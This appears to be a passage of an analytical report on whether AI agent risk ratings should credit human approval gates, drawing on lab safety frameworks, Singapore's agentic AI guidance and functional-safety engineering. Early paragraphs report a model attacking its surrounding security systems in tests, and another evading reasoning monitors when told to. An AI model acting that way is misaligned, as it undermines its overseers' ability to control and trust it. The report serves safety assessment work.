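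OpenAI then considered two ways Astra might cause harm. A criminal might use it for an attack, or it might take unauthorised actions that its user did not want. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added programs that detect abuse and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, which left the other safeguards to deal with the rest.

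OpenAI relied on training to prevent unauthorised actions, and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when OpenAI gave it very hard tasks without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

Human approval is part of a safeguard at this point. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. If a customer's own software is using the model, the task stops.

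OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra two days after publishing that judgement. The model kept its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Neither document estimates how much risk remains, so readers can't work out how much each safeguard contributed. The demonstrated attacks are stronger evidence of Astra's ability than the published tests are of how well its safeguards will work.

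Dots came out almost four weeks after Astra's cyber rating. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users choose what the agents may do on their own, and how the product has a separate check before the agents act. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the security check in ChatGPT Wallet uses Face ID. These controls had no effect on Astra's rating. But the rating doesn't measure how often a Dot would buy the wrong thing, because the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't cover ordinary payment mistakes.

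OpenAI had also separated these questions for an earlier agent. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, treats the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level. A different part of the card covers the confirmations that the agent requests from users, among other product-specific mitigations.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

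A threshold is harder to assess when it concerns AI doing research that people currently direct and check. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably came from automating the research.

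For the second case, Anthropic looks for progress at double the earlier rate. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, together they give a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is roughly an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, caused much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

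An approval gate could change the result of the second test but not the first. The first concerns what the models could do if they replaced the staff, so requiring a person to approve every change makes no difference. The second measures how fast research progresses with all the company's rules in place. If approvals slowed the work enough, Anthropic could stay below the doubling rate with equally capable models. The gate would then affect whether a model crosses a capability threshold, which is rare, and the model might cross the threshold as soon as the company removed the gate.

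Anthropic's July revision makes this more likely. The company clarified that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress may not lead to. This is a reasonable aim, but it means the second test doesn't measure ability alone.

Outside reviewers have had trouble judging whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that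 METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public can't easily check how much of the speedup came from the models.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company.

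### What Google DeepMind's 88% figure measures

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. The figure, which Google DeepMind published, seems to show how much AI research still depends on people. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

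People may have been involved because the AI would have failed or produced worse code without help, or because the company wanted a person involved even when the AI could have finished alone. The wording somewhat favours the first explanation, since "steer or contribute" sounds like more than signing off. Large software companies commonly require a second person to approve every change, so a figure that included simple approval would probably be close to 100%. A person may well have approved many of the other 12% of changes too.

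But steering can also mean deciding what to build, which someone has to do however capable the AI is. An engineer who asks for a faster search tool isn't necessarily making up for a weakness in the AI or approving finished work. The 88% therefore probably includes some changes the AI could have made alone once it knew what was wanted.

The lab could separate these cases by repeating a sample of the changes without human help after the initial request. Suppose, hypothetically, that 880 of 1,000 changes involved a person. If the AI did 600 of those equally well alone, limited ability would explain at most the other 280, or 28% of all changes. If it did only 50 equally well alone, limited ability could explain up to 83%. The 88% figure could therefore greatly overstate what the AI can't do.

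A 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The 88% figure is evidence that the lab is well short of that threshold if people are involved because the AI fails without them, but it is little evidence either way if they are involved because of company rules.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That ratio doesn't show how much the agents could do without the researchers. OpenAI also wants people to stay involved as AI improves itself, according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. If it succeeds, people could still take part in much of the work long after the agents stopped needing their help, and a count of human involvement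 would increasingly reflect OpenAI's choice to keep them involved.

### Whether these tests ignore real conditions

An obvious criticism of testing frontier models without safeguards is that customers don't use them that way. The version customers get refuses some requests and is subject to monitoring and access rules, and an attacker also faces obstacles outside the computer. The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this criticism, acknowledging that many tests cover isolated tasks and leave out factors such as restricted access to hazardous materials. Finding that a model has a dangerous ability therefore doesn't show how often someone will use that ability to cause harm.

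Developers still test this way partly because attackers can remove safeguards. The Forum argues that even people with few resources may be able to get around a model's refusals or retrain it, and may find better methods months after release. Another reason is that if a model can't complete an attack with its refusals reduced and good tools supplied, the developer can conclude that the risk is low without relying on safeguards.

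Developers also consider real conditions at a later stage. Anthropic rates the risk left after mitigations, and OpenAI considers safeguards before release. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold, so not every protection depends on the rating. But these later judgements depend heavily on the companies' own views. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

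The argument about attackers is strongest when the attacker is the person giving approval. A criminal who asks an agent to break into a hospital's computers will approve every step, so confirmation requests barely reduce that risk. Many frontier thresholds concern this kind of misuse, which is a good reason for developers to ignore user approval when setting those thresholds.

A company has better grounds for counting the accounts clerk's approval as a safeguard than a frontier developer has for counting an anonymous user's. The clerk works for the company, did not write the fraudulent invoice and has a reason to stop it. If the bank's software enforces the approval, a cleverly worded invoice can't remove that requirement, though it might still fool the clerk.

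## The case for rating the system as it is deployed, with the gate in place

The opposite position is that a rating should describe the system a company actually runs. A payment that the clerk rejects costs the company nothing. On this view, an accounts agent that can't pay anyone without approval is safer than one that can, so a rating that treats them alike is inaccurate.

An assessor could account for the gate by leaving payments out of the agent's profile, or by listing them and lowering the score because the clerk must approve them. A gate rarely deals with every risk that comes with a function, so an assessor who leaves the function out may overlook the risks that remain.

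### Actual exposure

Suppose the company also runs a refund agent, which sends customers 2,000 unchecked refunds a month. If 1% are wrong and each mistake costs $400, the company loses 20 × $400 = $8,000 a month. The accounts agent, on the figures used earlier, would lose $20,000 without the clerk but loses $5,000 with the clerk. An assessor who ignores the clerk will rank the accounts agent as the bigger problem, and the company may spend its next month of security work on it even though the refund agent is losing more money.

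That ranking depends on what share of bad payments the clerk stops. The two agents cost the same when the clerk stops 60% of them, since $20,000 × (1 − 0.60) = $8,000. If the clerk stops fewer, the accounts agent costs more.

Supporters can also point out that nobody plans to run the accounts agent without its clerk. The agent works under a payment limit and the bank's own fraud checks, and it uses a model whose developer trained it to refuse some harmful requests. An assessor who leaves out the clerk but keeps these other safeguards needs a reason for treating the clerk differently. One possible reason is that the clerk's step is easier to remove, since a manager can drop it in an afternoon but the company can't easily undo the model's training. That distinction is fair, but it applies equally to the payment limit, which the agent can lift once a manager agrees.

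### Capabilities as actions a system can take autonomously

Read literally, the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, comes close to leaving out functions that need human approval altogether. The framework first appeared in July 2025 and is meant to help organisations manage the safety and security risks of agents. It is also abbreviated to ARC, but it is separate from the robotics proposal and the TrustX scheme.

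Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define capabilities as the actions a system can "autonomously execute" with the tools and resources available to it. They prefer to base rules on capabilities rather than tools because many search tools give an agent much the same ability, while a single connection to a code-hosting service can let it do many different things. They would scrutinize systems with more capabilities more closely and give low-risk systems a "lighter touch".

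Their list has 13 capabilities, from planning to running code. Two cover dealings with people outside the organisation, and their definitions differ on human involvement.

| | Official Communication | Business Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Write and directly publish messages that formally represent the organisation | Exchange money, services or commitments with outsiders |
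| Condition in the definition | "without human oversight" | "within authorized limits" |
| Specific risks | Recipients are misled about whether a person or an agent wrote the message; the agent makes inaccurate promises | The agent exceeds its authority; payment credentials leak |
| Human approval as a suggested control | For messages on sensitive matters | Before any transaction |

On a strict reading, an agent that emails customers only after an employee signs off does not have the Official Communication capability. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the accounts agent has the Business Transactions capability. Its payments stay within authorised limits, as the entry for that capability requires, and the entry contains no condition about oversight. But the general definition includes the word "autonomously", and the agent can't pay anyone without the clerk.

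### What happens to an email function that needs sign-off

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* explains how to apply the framework in four steps. Suppose a company's agent answers customer complaints by email, and an employee must approve every message.

1. **Identify capabilities.** The developers list what the system does and match it to the list of capabilities. GovTech's example is a system that "sends emails autonomously", which counts as official communication. The complaints agent doesn't send emails autonomously, so on the strict reading its email function drops out here.
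2. **Evaluate risks.** The developers look up the risks of each capability, score their impact and likelihood, and keep those above a threshold that the organisation has set. Nobody scores the two risks of Official Communication.
3. **Adopt or adapt controls.** The developers review the recommended controls for each remaining risk. They never reach the ones for official messages.
4. **Assess residual risks.** They consider what could still go wrong with the controls in place, and add more if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

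The developers would still consider whether the complaints agent makes things up, because the framework includes baseline risks that apply to every agent and a separate capability for conversing in ordinary language.

The more serious loss is that the rating would miss risks that sign-off doesn't address. An employee who reads a draft may notice that it promises a refund the company doesn't offer. But sign-off doesn't ensure that customers know an AI system wrote the message, and the developers would miss the recommendation to disclose this. Similarly, if payments were left out of the accounts agent's profile, nobody would score the risk that its banking login leaks. A thief with that login could bypass the clerk unless the bank itself enforced the approval.

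There is reason to doubt that Khoo and colleagues intended the strict reading, because they list human approval among the controls for both capabilities. If requiring approval removed a capability, an agent could lose Official Communication as soon as its developers applied this recommended control to all its messages, which would bring back the circularity problem.

"Autonomously" could also mean only that the agent carries out the steps itself, whether or not someone has agreed to them. One of the paper's hypothetical examples, an app-building agent called Vibe Coder, moves an app to a test environment only if the user is happy with a preview. Khoo and colleagues still credit it with running code and managing systems. This is weak evidence for that reading, because the agent also does both before the user sees the preview. One more sentence in the definition, on whether an action that needs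 a person's approval can be autonomous, would settle the question.

### Human checking in the fact-checker example

Even if a function stays in the profile, human checking can lower its score before anyone chooses controls. GovTech Singapore illustrates the four steps with a fact-checking system that its staff built. Six agents break a text into claims, decide which need checking, search the web and an internal database, and judge whether each claim is true.

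In the example, each of 35 risks has a score equal to its impact multiplied by its likelihood. Six score above the cutoff of 9 (3 × 3), including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent (4 × 5) and invented facts (4 × 4).

Four of the 29 risks that drop out do so partly because users can judge or check the results themselves. For example, erratic answers from a weak model score only 2 × 1 because suspicious users can verify a claim independently. Bias from a model's training data scores 3 × 2 because users can look for confirmation elsewhere. These checks aren't approval gates, since the fact-checker only gives its users information. But the assessors still gave credit for human checking in step two, although the framework doesn't introduce controls until step three.

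This probably didn't change which of the fact-checker's risks were kept. All four have a likelihood of 1 or 2, so even with an impact of 4, the highest score would be 4 × 2 = 8, which is below the threshold.

Counting the clerk could easily change the accounts agent's rating. Suppose the company gives unauthorised payments an impact of 4 and, without the clerk, a likelihood of 3, for a score of 12. Counting the clerk might reduce the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8. The risk would then fall below the threshold, so the developers would never reach the recommended controls, one of which is to have a person confirm every transaction. The rating would depend on the clerk, but the framework would not require the company to keep one.

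The examples also make different assumptions about how carefully people check. Khoo and colleagues say that misalignment in a research assistant would have little impact, because a person views and verifies its reports. Yet they rate the impact of unqualified specialist advice from the same assistant at 4 out of 5, because users are likely to trust it.

Both scores can be right, because a reader can easily see that a report has wandered off its topic but may not know enough medicine to recognise bad medical advice. Similarly, the clerk might notice an invoice for ten times the usual amount but miss a changed digit in a supplier's account number. An assessor who gives credit for human checking should therefore do so separately for each risk, based on what the person checking can notice.

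### Keeping the function on record while crediting the gate

Singapore's national guidance, which draws partly on GovTech's work, avoids the problem of functions dropping out. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

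IMDA illustrates this with software engineering agents, one of which can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. IMDA classes this agent as having a larger action-space and less autonomy. By the same logic, the accounts agent would have payments in its action-space, and needing the clerk's approval would reduce its autonomy.

In IMDA's risk assessment, more autonomy makes errors more likely, while the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad an error would be. The clerk can therefore lower the likelihood of a bad payment without changing the estimate of how much it would cost. If the company later removed the clerk, the assessor would revise the autonomy entry and the likelihood but wouldn't need to add payments, which would already be on the list. IMDA doesn't specify how much the clerk's approval should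 lower the likelihood. Its explanation of autonomy as a risk factor mentions only whether the agent must follow a set procedure, so assessors have to decide for themselves.

### Rewarding gates and saving effort

Another argument for rating the deployed system is that it gives developers a reason to add gates. The team that runs the accounts agent has less reason to pay for a clerk if the agent gets the same rating without one. Under GovTech's framework, a shorter profile can save a lot of work. Khoo and colleagues find 38 applicable risks for their research assistant, ten of which need controls. Vibe Coder, which has more capabilities, has 48, of which 25 need controls, partly because the company in that example set a lower threshold. A team might well add a sign-off step if doing so removed a capability from the profile.

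But the team would get the same reward for an approval button that an employee presses without reading anything, so it might add approval steps mainly to reduce its paperwork. Srivastava's requirement for evidence that a safeguard works would make this harder, though it would also require more testing.

A company can also reward teams for adding approval gates without changing the capability rating, as ExxonMobil does when it accepts a system only under supervision. The argument from incentives is therefore strongest against schemes in which adding a gate does not change what a team must do.

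Supporters also argue that rating the deployed system directs effort where it is needed. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent's work "becomes impractical at scale", and the same is true of detailed risk reviews. If an employee already reads every email the complaints agent writes, the company might do better to spend its reviewers' time on an agent whose emails nobody reads.

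But a company can direct its effort without giving credit for gates in advance. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, introduced an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it was realistic for a person to review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

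| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing; the agent does not handle these requests |

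Engineers approve fixes only in the middle tier, so their time goes to a minority of requests. Their approval can't lower the tier, because the tier determines whether they have to approve. Dayos considered only whether human review would be feasible and gave no credit for review that already takes place. The case study reports that replacing the old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licensing, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the boundaries between tiers are in the right places.

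### When the gate fails or someone turns it off

A rating that gives credit for a gate is only as accurate as the assessor's estimate of how well the gate works. If the clerk's real catch rate is 25% rather than 75%, the accounts agent loses $15,000 a month instead of $5,000. The company may also have relaxed other safeguards because of the low rating. If it raised the payment limit because a clerk was checking everything, each mistake the clerk missed could be larger.

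Supporters can reply that this is a reason to measure the gate. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. Its May 2026 update suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Under the invented figures for the accounts agent, the clerk should reject about three bad payments a month. If the clerk rejected none for three months, either the agent would have stopped making mistakes or the clerk would have stopped noticing them. The company couldn't tell which from the override rate, so it would also have to look for bad payments that went through.

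Another difficulty is that the rating can change when someone changes a setting. The accounts agent might be low-risk on Monday and high-risk on Tuesday, with the same model and the same connection to the bank. In one sense this is correct, since the risk has changed. The problem is making sure someone notices and rates the agent again.

IMDA describes risk assessment as a repeated process in which an organisation reassesses an agent if monitoring finds an anomaly. But removing a gate may not produce an anomaly for weeks, so it would be safer for the removal itself to trigger a new rating. For example, the company could configure the banking software so that nobody can remove the clerk's step until an assessor has recorded a rating for the agent without it.

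Rating the system as deployed would be harder for a product with many customers, each of whom can choose when the agent asks for approval. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, too many to rate one by one. The developer could base the main rating on the least restrictive combination that a customer can select without anyone else's permission, and publish lower ratings for a few common configurations with approvals turned on. If customers can turn off every approval themselves, the main rating would count all the gated functions in full.

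## The case for counting routine functions and treating exceptional ones differently

Under a middle position, an assessor would count every function used in normal operation, even if a person approves each use, but could note emergency functions separately or give them less weight. The accounts agent's rating would include sending payments, because paying suppliers is its job and the clerk's approval is a normal step in that job. Lifting the payment limit, which happens about twice a year, would appear in a separate note or carry less weight.

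Counting routine functions and treating exceptional ones differently has some appeal. An agent that pays 400 invoices a month is rated as more than a form-filling program, and a function that the company hardly uses doesn't determine the whole rating. By contrast, Liu and colleagues don't score how often an agent uses a function, so an agent that takes an irreversible action once a year gets the same tier as one that takes it every minute.

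### Support for the position in rating schemes

Published support for the middle position is mostly implicit. Many organisations rate risks by likelihood and consequence, and rare use can lower the likelihood. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI projects, combines the two in a matrix. A risk with moderate consequences is high if it is almost certain to occur, but medium if it is only likely or possible. A risk with major or severe consequences is high in all three cases. Likelihood therefore makes less difference as the possible damage grows, which weakens the case for discounting a rare but very harmful function.

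Two recent proposals for rating agents in finance do not lower the rating when a capability is rarely used. One of them, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), scores a bank's agents partly by their tools, weighted by severity. It counts the tools registered to each agent, "not a runtime invocation count", so a tool for lifting payment limits would add the same amount to the score whether the agent used it twice a year or twice an hour.

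They also point out that an agent chooses its tools while it works, based on how it interprets the task. "Twice a year" is therefore a forecast, unless software stops the agent from lifting the limit a third time. They cap the total for tools so that a long list can't raise an agent's tier by itself, which partly answers the worry that counting rare functions would make every agent look dangerous.

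*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence. It classes moving funds as irreversible, and changing permissions or infrastructure as both irreversible and risk-amplifying. Lifting a payment limit probably belongs with the permission changes, so the accounts agent's exceptional function would be in a more serious class than its routine one. Considering the type of action alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that only reads data as lower-risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. An agent's profile normally becomes void if a company later gives the agent a more consequential type of action, and Hsu and colleagues make no exception for actions it will seldom take.

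Noting some functions separately has better support. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a register of consequential events, which records why each action matters, whether it can be reversed, who approves it and where problems are escalated. The register would include the accounts agent's payments as well as its limit changes, because an action's consequences, not its rarity, determine whether it is listed.

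### Three meanings of "routine"

"Routine" can describe how often an agent uses a function, how carefully a person approves it, or whether anyone approves it at all. A rating guide that doesn't specify the meaning could lead assessors to discount the wrong functions.

The middle position depends on whether a function belongs to normal operation. This is not quite the same as how often the function is used, though frequency is the most obvious meaning of "exceptional". If the accounts agent paid the company's annual tax bill, it would use that function half as often as it lifts the limit, but the function would still count in full because the payment is planned and expected.

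People also call an approval routine when the approver gives it as a matter of course. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints may turn into routine approvals if there are too many actions for anyone to review carefully. This affects how much the approval requirement should count as a safeguard. The law has its own tests for human review that is only nominal.

Hsu and colleagues have a tier for agents whose every material action needs approval, but an agent qualifies only if its approval log shows that people take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the agent moves up to the next tier, for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help only when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises. The accounts agent could therefore move up a tier because the clerk had stopped reading, with no change to its software.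 Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

In a third usage, routine actions are the ones that run without approval, and only exceptions go to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a policy in which low-risk, reversible, routine actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions trigger a notification, with perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. On Narayanan and Nagaraj's five-level autonomy scale, an agent that needs approval for every action is at level 1, and one whose routine actions go unreviewed is at level 4. At level A4 in *Separating Capability from Permission*, people are likewise available only for exceptions.

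Suppose the accounts agent paid invoices below $10,000 by itself and sent larger ones to the clerk. The large payments would be exceptions because the company considered them more dangerous. An assessor who gave exceptional actions less weight would discount the payments that could cost the most. The middle position makes sense only if "exceptional" means outside normal operation, rather than just "serious enough to need a person".

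### Expected losses from payments and limit changes

New invented figures show how much frequency matters. In this example, the agent is more accurate than in the earlier ones, and the clerk catches fewer mistakes.

| | Payments | Limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 4,800 | 2 |
| Share that are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss from each wrong one | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss before the gate | $24,000 | $40,000 |
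| Catch rate | 50% | 90% |
| Expected yearly loss after the gate | $12,000 | $4,000 |

Without approvals, the expected loss from payments is 4,800 × 1/1,000 × $5,000 = $24,000 a year. For limit changes it is 2 × 1/100 × $2,000,000 = $40,000. The agent makes 2,400 payments for every limit change, but limit changes are the larger risk because each is ten times as likely to involve a mistake, and a mistake costs 400 times as much.

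Approvals reverse the order. The clerk stops half the bad payments, leaving $12,000, and the manager stops 90% of the bad limit changes, leaving $4,000. The limit changes fell to second place because the manager was careful, not because they were rare, so this result supports the middle position less than it seems to. If the manager caught only half of them, $20,000 would remain and the exceptional function would again be the larger risk. The two risks are equal when the manager catches 70%, since $40,000 × 0.30 = $12,000.

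The calculation also shows that giving rare functions less weight can discount them for rarity twice. The $40,000 already reflects that the agent lifts the limit only twice a year, and a rating guide that counted exceptional functions at a tenth of their risk would cut it to $4,000. That happens to equal the expected loss left by the manager's 90% catch rate, but the figure would stay at $4,000 even if the manager approved everything. If the assessor also reduced it for the manager's checks, it would fall to $400, a tenth of the expected loss that remains.

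Giving exceptional functions less weight makes more sense in a scheme that ignores frequency, such as one that scores only the worst thing an agent could do. Even there, an assessor could estimate how often each function is used instead of sorting functions into two groups.

The averages also don't show how often losses occur or how large each one is. The company would lose money to bad payments in most years. With the manager catching nine in ten, a bad limit change would get through about once in 500 years (2 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.002 a year) and cost $2 million. That averages $4,000 a year, which shouldn't much reassure a company that could not survive a $2 million loss.

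It would also know much less about the rare function. Nearly five bad payments a year would soon give it a rough idea of the agent's error rate on payments. But with two limit changes a year and 1 in 100 wrong, it would wait 50 years on average for a bad one, so the 1 in 100 can only be a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 20, the expected loss before the gate would be $200,000. An assessor should therefore be less confident about an exceptional function's rating. That is a reason to note the function separately, but not to lower its rating.

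### Severity and reversibility

The $2 million depends on what happens after the agent lifts the limit. The manager can restore the old limit in seconds, but the company may not recover a large payment made in the meantime. An assessor who looked only at the change to the limit might miss this and call the step harmless and fully reversible. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents take account of risk, separates whether someone can technically restore the data from whether anyone can take back the consequences in practice.

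*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) offers a severity scale that can rate the two steps together. The scale is based on whether an action is reversible, whether it affects other people, and whether it gives anyone new access or expands what they can do. The top level applies to sequences of two or more completed actions that become steadily more severe. Lifting the limit and then sending a fraudulent payment above the old limit would probably qualify. This approach bases the severity of the limit change on the payments it makes possible.

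*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insuring losses caused by agents, weights actions by how irreversible they are: 0.00 for reading data, 0.20 for a database entry that can be rolled back, 0.80 for sending an email and 0.90 for a committed financial transaction. The weights don't depend on how often the agent acts. Companies should adjust them where backups, transaction logs or approval workflows change how reversible an action is.

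An assessor should apply that last adjustment carefully, because the clerk's check doesn't make a bad payment any easier to recover. The assessor should lower the irreversibility weight only if the workflow also holds each payment for a day, so that someone can cancel it.

### Protections for rare and frequent demands

Engineers have dealt for decades with safeguards that act rarely. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protections, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. A demand is an occasion when a protection has to act. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe three modes. A low-demand protection faces less than one demand a year, a high-demand one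 faces more than one, and a continuous one works all the time as part of normal operation.

For low-demand protections, engineers measure the average probability that the protection fails when needed. For continuous ones, they measure dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, explain that IEC 61511 allows either measure for high-demand protections but doesn't say how to choose. Both measures lead to the same four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, so a protection that is rarely needed still has to meet a reliability target. The per-demand measure gives a simple formula:

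accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

Lundteigen and colleagues apply it to a flare system, which burns off gas when pressure builds up. An automatic valve has to open, and a mechanical device backs it up. The target is for the whole system to fail less than once in 10,000 years. The automatic valve may fail no more than once in 200 demands if there are two demands a year, or once in 2,000 if there are 20.

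That gives the middle position some support. If two functions could do equal harm, the company can accept a less reliable gate on the one that goes wrong less often. But the engineers keep the accident target fixed and work out how reliable the protection has to be. A discount for rare functions would lower the rating without any check that the gate was good enough.

For the accounts agent, a demand is best read as a bad request, because that is when the approver has to refuse. The clerk faces 4.8 demands a year and the manager 0.02, or one every 50 years. A manager who misses one bad request in ten would fall just short of SIL 1, which requires a protection to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The clerk, who misses half, would fall far short. To meet the flare system's target without a backup, the manager could miss no more than one bad request in 200.

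The dividing line can distort a rating. If every request counted as a demand, the manager's two requests a year would make the gate high-demand. In the flare example, the valve needs SIL 3 under the per-demand measure at 20 demands a year, but SIL 1 under the per-hour measure, however often the pressure rises. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) warns that using the per-demand measure for frequent demands can lead to over-engineering. A rating guide that treated functions differently above and below some number of uses could produce similar jumps.

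### Testing a gate that is seldom needed

Regular testing is the practice most worth borrowing. A valve that hasn't moved for months may have seized without anyone noticing. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that the flare valve, with two demands a year, would need a test about every 2,439 hours, or 3.6 times a year. A target ten times stricter would require ten times as many tests. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and suggest giving credit for successful responses to real demands.

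A company could test its manager with planted requests to lift the limit. By the calculation used earlier for the clerk, the manager would have to catch 29 out of 29 before the company could be 95% confident of a miss rate below 10%. At two real requests a year, that is more than 14 years' worth. If the company ran all the tests in one year, the manager would see mostly drills and might become unusually suspicious or start treating real requests as drills.

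Real events are also harder to count as tests of human approval. A valve that opens under pressure has shown that it works, but a manager who approves a legitimate request hasn't shown that they would reject a bad one. Only bad requests test that, and the company may not find out about the ones the manager approved by mistake.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly compares the effectiveness of controls on AI to the failure probability of a safety barrier. But people differ from valves in ways that affect the calculation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists time pressure, alert fatigue, excessive trust in automation and manipulation by the model's output as reasons human oversight can fail. Two requests a year to lift the limit won't tire the manager, although people may miss errors they rarely see.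 Time pressure is a bigger concern, because a request may arrive while a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries.

Engineers also multiply the failure probabilities of separate protections, which is correct only if the protections fail independently. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of hazards. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, both miss 20% and the assistant adds no protection. A well-forged invoice could likewise fool the accounts agent into requesting a higher limit and then fool the manager, who may see the same document.

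### How security teams handle emergency access

Information security has a closer equivalent to the limit-lifting function. Organisations keep "break glass" accounts, named after the glass over a fire alarm, for use only when normal accounts don't work. Microsoft recommends having at least two for its Entra identity service, each with the highly privileged Global Administrator role.

Security teams keep these accounts separate, as the middle position suggests, but watch them more closely because they are so powerful. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* calls them "both a safeguard and a liability". Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends a high-priority alert for every sign-in, a review of every use and a test every three months. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* requires the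 security team to confirm the emergency before granting access, log everything the user does and review it within 24 hours. The credentials change immediately afterwards.

In hospitals, exceptional access can become routine. Many patient record systems let staff open a record in an emergency without the usual authorisation. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions, and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a study in Norway found that staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and that about 45% of users had done so. The two accounts may describe the same research, so they may not be independent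 evidence. Still, an assessor who had given this access a low weight because it was meant for emergencies would have badly underestimated how often staff used it.

The accounts agent could drift in the same way. If suppliers raised their prices, more invoices would exceed the limit, and the manager might approve an increase every week. Fifty limit changes a year would raise the expected loss before the gate from $40,000 to $1 million, if the other figures stayed the same. A company that treats a function as exceptional should therefore set a maximum number of uses, enforce it in software if possible, and rate the agent again when it reaches that number.

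Srivastava's rule for recording exceptions to deployment conditions would also be suitable here. Each exception needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and granting one doesn't change how strong the evidence is for any safety claim. The expiry would be especially useful. Suppose the banking software allowed only one payment after each limit change, of no more than $100,000, and then restored the old limit. The most the company could lose from one bad change would fall from $2 million to $100,000, and the expected loss, before taking the manager's approval into account, would fall from $40,000 to $2,000 a year.

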